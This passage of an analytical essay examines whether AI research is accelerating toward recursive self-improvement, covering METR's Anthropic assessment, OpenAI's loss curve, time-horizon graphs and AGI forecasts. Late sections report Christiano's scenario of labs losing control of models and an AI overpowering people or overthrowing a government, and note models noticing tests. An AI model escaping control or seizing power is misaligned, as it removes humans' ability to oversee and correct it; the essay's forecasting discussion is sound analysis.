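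Progress in AI software would explode if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1, but *r* is difficult to measure. It is usually estimated by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research grew. Suppose a lab's software became three times as efficient while the total research behind it doubled. Then *r* = ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If someone else counts the same research differently and finds that it quadrupled, *r* is about 0.8. Whether to count researchers, their hours, their skill or the chips they used is a matter of judgement, and the labs keep most of the figures private. *r* may also fall over time as researchers use up the easier ideas.

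Economists have begun to work on the question. In July 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published a paper in its informal *Notes* series by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. So far, the case for a value above or below 1 depends heavily on assumptions like these.

### When research needs chips

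In the model, research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes a lot of computing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a standard economic formula in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. In that formula, doubling the labour while the number of chips stays the same multiplies research output by √2, or about 1.41.

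With this added to the feedback model, each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. For *r* = 1.5 the factor is 1.12, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding. For *r* = 0.7 the factor is 1.9. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 2.

Labs' computing also grows over time. If a lab's computing doubled every year, it would keep up with the first doubling in the table, and the left-hand column would begin much as before. By the fifth doubling, the lab would need twice the computing in under five months, and factories and power stations would probably be too slow to supply it. Better software could make up part of the difference, since halving the computing each experiment needs lets the lab run twice as many. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models.

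People can be a bottleneck too. If AI did 80% of the research instantly and humans did the rest at their current speed, research would go only five times as fast. Anthropic expects code review to become such a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. It also lists chip production, the electricity grid and the links between chips as possible limits, but thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

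### Code and judgement at Anthropic

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold over the same period. Anthropic concedes that this increase overstates the gain in productivity, but it is hard to say by how much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Others at METR disagree.

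Staff have given higher figures. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the number to mean that AI helped as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings, four times as fast, and considered this very unlikely.

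Tests with a fixed goal depend less on opinion. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a more ambitious experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring. The result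 also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

People expect choosing what to do next to be the last part of research that AI takes over. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the human's. It favoured the model 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the human had chosen badly, these results can't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative because both were tested on the same cases, though a Claude judge may prefer answers that resemble its own.

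All of this evidence comes from a company that was preparing to sell shares, and most of it concerns particular tasks. A lab could speed up every task its engineers do and still wait just as long for its next large training run. Measuring RSI requires finding out whether models are improving faster and, if so, why.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to do both in a study described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and went through internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

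The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's preferred analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
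| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

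Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed it to keep "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" from getting out. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see it. Anyone who accepts the 80% figure therefore has to rely largely on METR's judgement, although the 1.9 figure has a public basis.

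Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and read only the public version, estimated how much researchers' labour would have to speed up for the pace of progress to double. If training compute and better methods normally contribute half of the progress each, and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast. Cotra settled on two to three times. Researchers also need experiments, so by the square-root formula their labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Some of the easy ideas have already been found, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

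Cotra finds this alarming because, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic also gives Ngo some support. A tenfold speed-up in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. For the pace to reach four times the old one, with compute growing as before, methods would have to improve seven times as fast, and labour would have to speed up 49-fold. That is over five times the ninefold speed-up that the first doubling requires, even before counting the ideas that researchers have used up. AI may well provide that much labour. The self-reported speed-up rose from four to about twelve between March and the autumn, and at that rate would pass 49 in less than a year. But that extrapolation relies on employees' impressions of their own productivity, which Anthropic itself expected to be too high.

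In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the speed-up: Anthropic may have got a one-off benefit from reasoning models a year after the rest of the industry. The best models across all developers began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the industry's best models should by now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't.

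METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits this account, but it also fits METR's suggestion that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The late-benefit theory predicts that Anthropic's pace will now stay level, while the feedback theory predicts that it will keep rising, so another year of scores should do much to show which is right.

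Anthropic has promised to treat such a change as a threshold. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it may imminently meet this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

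Many people outside the labs had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the automation of AI research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR is right, people who took RSI seriously had underestimated it, which counts against the view that their beliefs went beyond the evidence.

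### OpenAI's loss curve

In late November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, a comparison of how badly 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted the same sample of the company's own code. This measure, called loss, is calculated on text the model hasn't seen. Language models first learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Loss is measured in logarithms, so small differences matter. If these are natural logarithms, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, now falls by about 14% a year, compared with 2% before.

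The figure of seven isn't comparable to METR's two, because loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their loss was roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of abilities and o3 scored 149, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning. So models improved rapidly by other means during the slow years on OpenAI's graph. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its test sample is small.

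We also can't tell from a faster fall in loss whether people or AI did the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research coming together at once. A company that fixes a long-standing problem, applies two years of saved-up ideas and then uses the chips it has accumulated would produce the same bend in the loss curve. gw argues that anyone who credits AI should first rule this out, but doesn't insist that it happened.

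On its own, the loss record is therefore poor evidence for RSI. Both it and METR's measurement have a natural explanation in which a company catches up after a delay, but the company is different in each case, which is a little suspicious. The two delays could have ended within a few months of each other by chance. It would be less surprising if something common to both companies, such as coding agents that had become good enough to use, had helped them catch up.

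On 4 December Anthropic responded with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to limit AI development, because it doesn't depend on the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

### Problems that can't be marked automatically

Salvaggio accepts that models have improved greatly at coding and mathematics, but he doubts that this will spread to everything an AI would need to improve itself. In both subjects a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can reward a model for each correct answer and train it on millions of them. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate also have answers that a computer can check. A model could keep improving on such tests without getting better at deciding what is worth investigating.

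Epoch AI's research on the earlier acceleration gives him some support. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI ability at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not been training their models for those conditions.

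Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment that tested AI agents on AI research. Its designers took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to answer the questions without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but, in Salvaggio's account, failed spectacularly at the rest, ignoring feedback and persisting with approaches that were obviously not working. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which amplifies noise.

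The graders had each spent months on one approach and may have marked down others. But the task also differed from the one in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, where people had decided in advance what would count as an answer and the agents did far better than the humans. At NeurIPS, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle the question. The limit of what agents could automate in 2026 lay roughly between these two kinds of task.

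One reply to Salvaggio is that AI development has more checkable answers than most sciences. A computer can calculate pretraining loss and measure how long a piece of training code takes to run. An AI that could only lower such numbers could still make its successor much stronger. Anthropic makes the broader argument that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, research would speed up a great deal even if humans kept supplying all the judgement. It would eventually run into the 80% problem, unless models learn judgement too, as they have learned other things they were once bad at.

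Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts more of the labs' forecast but disputes that superintelligence in every field will follow soon after AI research is automated. He observes that an industry that once looked for general intelligence has converged on coding and AI research because it expects this to happen. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that an AI could become superhuman at improving its scores, and at making AIs that improve their scores, while remaining mediocre at diplomacy or running a hospital.

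This objection is the most useful to Ngo because it allows for RSI. But it needs qualifying, because some things AI does well already give whoever owns the AI power over other people. In 2026 one of these was finding software vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks.

### What a fast explosion would leave to others

Suppose, then, that RSI happens and is fast. Whether it decides everything depends partly on how far ahead the leader gets, and the feedback model has something to add here. When software takes 12 months to double, a company with a three-month lead has software 1.2 times as good as its nearest rival's. Once the doubling time is down to one month, the same three months are worth at least three doublings, and the leader's software is at least eight times as good. If *r* is high enough, small leads turn into enormous ones without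 anyone making a mistake. If progress slows instead, the leader's advantage shrinks and several companies end up with much the same thing. (Theft or imitation would narrow the gap in either case.)

This is the best argument for roon's view, and it doesn't require the companies to work in secret. They could have customers, shareholders and METR's staff in the building, as they do now, and the last few months before an intelligence explosion could still matter more than the ten years before it. The argument is even stronger for people who expect, as MIRI does, that the result would escape human control, because people would then have little left to decide.

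Yet being eight times as good at AI research is different from being eight times as powerful. In 2022 Ngo asked Filan to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists thinking 1,000 times as fast as normal. He said that their progress would be wild, but that they would find it much harder to engage with the outside world. If they designed a new drug in an afternoon, a two-year patient trial would still take two years. They would also need someone to build the factory, and a regulator, landowner or trade union could say no.

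The economist Noah Smith thinks that something like this has already happened. He writes on his blog, Noahpinion, that AGI "is certainly here", since humans' remaining advantages disappear almost as fast as anyone identifies them. Yet he says that "the world remains much the same", apart from a boom in data centres. Smith's observation counts against people who expected the first AGI to transform the world within weeks, but it is weaker evidence about what comes later. If *S* has doubled only a few times since AI began to do research, even the left-hand column of the table would look unremarkable so far.

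In many scenarios, RSI is real and fast but doesn't settle everything else about the future. For example, AI research might accelerate for two or three years until chips or human judgement held it back, leaving several companies with extraordinary software. It would still be unclear who could use that software, who would be liable for the damage it did, which jobs people would choose to keep, and whether the gains would reach poor countries. People who had spent those years thinking only about RSI would have little to offer on these questions. In a more extreme scenario, one company's lead might grow so large that it or its models could override everyone who objected.

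Even in the second outcome, a lab on the edge of an explosion would need electricity, chips and permission to operate, in a country whose government drove one of Anthropic's models offline in June with export controls. Whether a government could still do that after ten more doublings depends on how much notice it gets, which could be many years if *r* is 0.7 and under five years if *r* is 1.5.

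## Are AGI forecasts too vague to plan by?

Ngo thinks most of the dates people give for AGI mean very little. In the June post, he wrote that most people who expect AGI by 2027 or 2028 have only a "vibes-based" definition of it and can't say what will have happened by then. He exempted a few forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people he had in mind, so "most" is his impression. It is easier to check whether public definitions of AGI would let anyone recognise it when it arrived.

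### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't specify which humans the AI has to outperform, or at what work. In 2023 a DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed levels instead of a single threshold. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "Expert" one does as well as the top 10%, and a "Virtuoso" one as well as the top 1%. These levels specify which humans to compare the AI with, but the team didn't supply a list of tasks, so two people can still put the same model on different levels.

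In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors defined AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided human thinking into ten abilities worth 10% each, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Other people can repeat the scoring, but the score doesn't track the abilities that would make AI decisive. A model could reach 90% with no long-term memory, and it would then struggle to hold down almost any job. A model could also prove famous theorems long before it reached 100%.

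Some people who gave early dates did describe what they expected. Anthropic told the White House science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That August, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said it was still "pretty well on track" to be buildable by the end of 2026, according to *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, whose author did not believe this prediction. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably meets Anthropic's standard in mathematics, but the company's list of disciplines also includes biology and engineering.

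Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* worked out what the prediction would mean and expected it to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It also noted that Anthropic had never said how likely the prediction was. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" might mean 25%. Redwood guessed that AI might make research engineering at the labs about twice as fast by early 2027. Later estimates of how much faster AI makes researchers at Anthropic range from a little over two times to about twelve times, so Redwood's sceptical forecast may have been too low.

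A definition of AGI can contain a number and still be vague. *My AI Opinions* (2026), an essay from the same month as Ngo's post, defines AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. AI could be "intelligent enough" to do those jobs without anyone having lost one. The essay argues that AI is already smart enough in one sense, because it can answer questions in quantum physics, and that it mostly lacks agency and awareness of its situation. A reader who wanted to bet against the forecast proposed a 5% fall in knowledge-work employment by the end of 2027 as the test. That is easy to check, but employment might not fall by then even if AI met the definition, because employers could be slow to use it.

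### Ngo's own predictions

Ngo set out his t-AGI scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). An AI is a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time *t* per task. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI can sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI can found a startup. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that would beat all eight billion people working together for a year. He thought the models of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

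One commenter doubted that the time a task takes determines how hard it is. He had once spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. He thought language models would never manage this without new algorithms, although they might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person a month. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think.

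In the same post he listed things he thought AI would more likely than not do by the end of 2025. His real guess for most of them was about nine months earlier, but he chose the later date to allow for stricter judges.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps alone, except the most complex | Broadly right |
| 5% of American adults report several romantic or sexual exchanges with a chatbot | Probably right: in a Brigham Young University survey, 19% had chatted with a simulated romantic partner |
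| AI beats any human at any computer task that an office worker can do in ten minutes | Wrong: agents still failed at many ordinary tasks on a screen |
| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Wrong unless people may join short clips together |
| AI understands its own situation as well as a human does | Arguable: models often noticed tests, but nobody has agreed on a human level |
| AI writes better real-world plans than any human, and better reviews than most peer reviewers | No agreed test |
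| AI writes award-winning stories and publishable books | Depends on the award and the publisher |
| The best humans are still better at novels, plans lasting several days, scientific breakthroughs and manual work | Right |

The scoring of two more predictions, about autonomous replication and about AIs cooperating without being trained to, depends on how one reads the tests. Ngo did fairly well on the predictions that can be scored clearly. He was also right about what would remain difficult, though by less than a year in the case of scientific breakthroughs. But nearly half of the list is hard to score, even though he was trying to be concrete. For example, testing whether an AI makes "better plans than any human" requires someone to choose the plans and the judges. Ngo partly failed his own standard, so anyone who holds lab employees to it should expect many of them to fail it too.

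Ngo guessed, very roughly, that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double every 5.4 months, and that AI would stay coherent over several days in 2029 or 2030. Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments. He expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, and thought AI would do nearly everything on Ngo's "still human" list by the end of 2027. If *t* was one second in spring 2023, it would be under four minutes by November 2026 at Ngo's rate. The best-known measurement of AI progress by then was about a week, but it covers mostly software. Nobody has measured *t* across most cognitive tasks, the range Ngo's scheme covers.

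### How METR makes its graph

That measurement is METR's time-horizon graph, which plots the length of task that models can do against their release dates. It first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). By early 2026 METR was using about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate. Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail.

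METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people time *t*, the curve gives the odds that the model succeeds:

odds = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

At *t* = *h*, the odds of success are one to one, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* describes how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a hypothetical slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

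The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knows the code would often be faster.

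Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and faster from 2024. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours, and Opus 4.6, in February 2026, about 12 hours. By May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update put the horizons of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

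The update also included tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports the lidar commenter's point that what a person does during a month matters as well as how long it takes.

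### A week or twelve minutes

The trend is more reliable than any single point on the graph. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that an error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that enlarging the task suite left the long-run doubling time at 196 days, though that comparison reused the old figures for the earliest models.

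Individual time horizon estimates depend a great deal on METR's choices. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours because the best-fitting curve was steeper. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

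The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons in earlier years.

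The largest disagreement is about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. Naam extended METR's scale to the best models of September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for Google's (about 9 minutes).

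The comparison is rough. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from other benchmarks, and critics told him that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would look very short. Even so, only a large error could account for a factor of 100. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

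Ngo calls METR's graph a recruiting tool, and it does recruit people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, a DeepMind engineer, calling the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". That doesn't make it a worse measurement. Charles Keeling's accurate graph of carbon dioxide in the air recruited many climate campaigners. METR has also published corrections that made its graph less striking, including one in March 2026 that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

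Recruiting does affect which measurements people see. A graph of how well models design tests for METR would be almost flat, and few people would share it. Someone who has seen only the famous graph may conclude that AI can do any week-long office task, which METR explicitly denies. Ngo's complaint about people who use the graph that way is fair, because a one-week horizon on software tasks doesn't define AGI or show when it will arrive.

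### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Kokotajlo's forecasts are specific. In April 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a slowdown lets people keep control. The story came with numbers that readers could check.

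In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecast and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on a well-known programming benchmark by the middle of the year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They also admitted that one of their original graphs contained an error. Coding horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace shown in a corrected version.

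Their later forecasts use defined milestones. A company has an "Automated Coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is the same idea applied to the company's research staff. The strongest milestone is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Date of forecast | What it predicted |
|---|---|
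| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team: a Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027, and a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI better than top experts at virtually everything |

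These definitions are much better than "AGI", but no company will ever have to choose between firing all its engineers and giving up AI, so an outsider would have to guess which it would choose. The forecast also rested partly on impressions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon, if any, is long enough for an Automated Coder.

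The November revision came mainly from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI assistance accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months earlier than *AI 2027* projected. Less than three months before, the team's most aggressive forecasting model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The team's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and relies on METR's heavily redacted report.

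Forecasters are right to update after such a surprise, but a lab that had planned around the January forecast would have had to bring its plans forward by more than a year within that same year. With precise definitions, people can see when a forecast changes, but the forecast may still be too unstable to plan by.

Precision hasn't guaranteed accuracy either. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast of a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March that already looked far too low, and METR's November figure of a working week is roughly at the 40-hour mark. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated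 it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it: what they expected within six months took between six and 18. Todd had argued that AGI might come by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he found his own numbers too low as well. On this evidence, people with vague definitions and short timelines had a better sense of the pace than many careful forecasters.

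### Christiano's one in three

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2026. In November, speaking as a private citizen on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year "on the current development trajectory, if we do not slow". He meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything, that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling, and that could overthrow a government.

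He thinks this could happen through a rapid intelligence explosion, during which the companies would quite likely lose control of their models. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have the abilities needed to overpower people. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

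He thinks slowing down later would be hard because the labs' security is too weak. If a company built a superintelligence and then held it back, China could steal it or the methods for making it. He therefore wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes AI will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

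This forecast has a probability, a deadline and a description of what the AI could do, so it easily meets Ngo's standard. It is still difficult to test, because letting an AI try to overthrow a government would be too dangerous, and because the forecast no longer applies if the labs slow down, as Christiano is asking them to.

If AI development continues at full speed and the year passes uneventfully, we will learn only a little about whose forecast is better. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence a 2% chance, while Christiano gives it 33%. The sceptic then expects an uneventful year with 98% probability, and Christiano with 67%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should move to about 60% for the sceptic after such a year. Settling the argument would take several of these years, and Christiano may well change his estimate in the meantime.

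### Dyson spheres by 2028

As a test, Ngo asked people with short timelines whether they expect Dyson spheres, nanotechnology or brain emulations by 2028. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of solar collectors that captures most of a star's light. Nanotechnology here means machines built to atomic precision, and a brain emulation is a working copy of a particular brain in a computer. If someone expects superintelligence by 2028 but none of these, Ngo suspects they haven't thought about what "superintelligence" means.

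The test works on people who believe that superintelligence can do anything almost at once. For everyone else, how hard each technology is to build matters too. A Dyson sphere is the clearest example. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. Capturing all of that would take 44 doublings of our energy supply. If AI took over all of industry in January 2027 and doubled the supply every month, which is extremely fast, it would finish in the second half of 2030. To finish by the end of 2028, it would have to double the supply every 17 days.

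Someone can therefore expect AI to take control of the world in 2028 and still expect the sky to look the same that year. Christiano's scenario requires an AI that can defeat a government, which people have done without nanotechnology. An expert who answers "no" to all three of Ngo's questions may have thought about them carefully.

He has a point that people seldom do this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but rarely work out how difficult it would be to build Dyson spheres, nanotechnology or "super bioweapons". Brain emulation would make a better test question than Dyson spheres, because it depends more on research and scanning equipment than on a vast industry. Someone who expects the equivalent of thousands of years of research by 2028 should be able to name the obstacles to brain emulation.

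A fairer test would be to have people name something they expect by the end of 2028 that Ngo doesn't, such as a lab that no longer employs human researchers or a model that designs useful tests for METR. Both sides will probably feel vindicated unless they write down in advance what would count as a correct prediction.

### When a vague deadline is good enough

A vague threshold can justify a deadline if the right decision is the same whatever the threshold means. Suppose three people at a lab mean different things by "AGI" and expect it in 2028, 2030 and 2035, and that protecting the lab's models from theft takes two years. In December 2026, the work must start immediately to be finished by the first person's date. The other two lose little by starting early because the models are already worth stealing, so all three can agree to start.

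The same three people would give a young researcher conflicting advice about a six-year project. If AI can do her whole job in 2028, she should probably drop the project. If AI in 2028 is an excellent programmer with poor judgement, she should keep going and let it write the code. A forecast of "AGI by 2028" is almost no use to her unless she knows which kind of AI it refers to.

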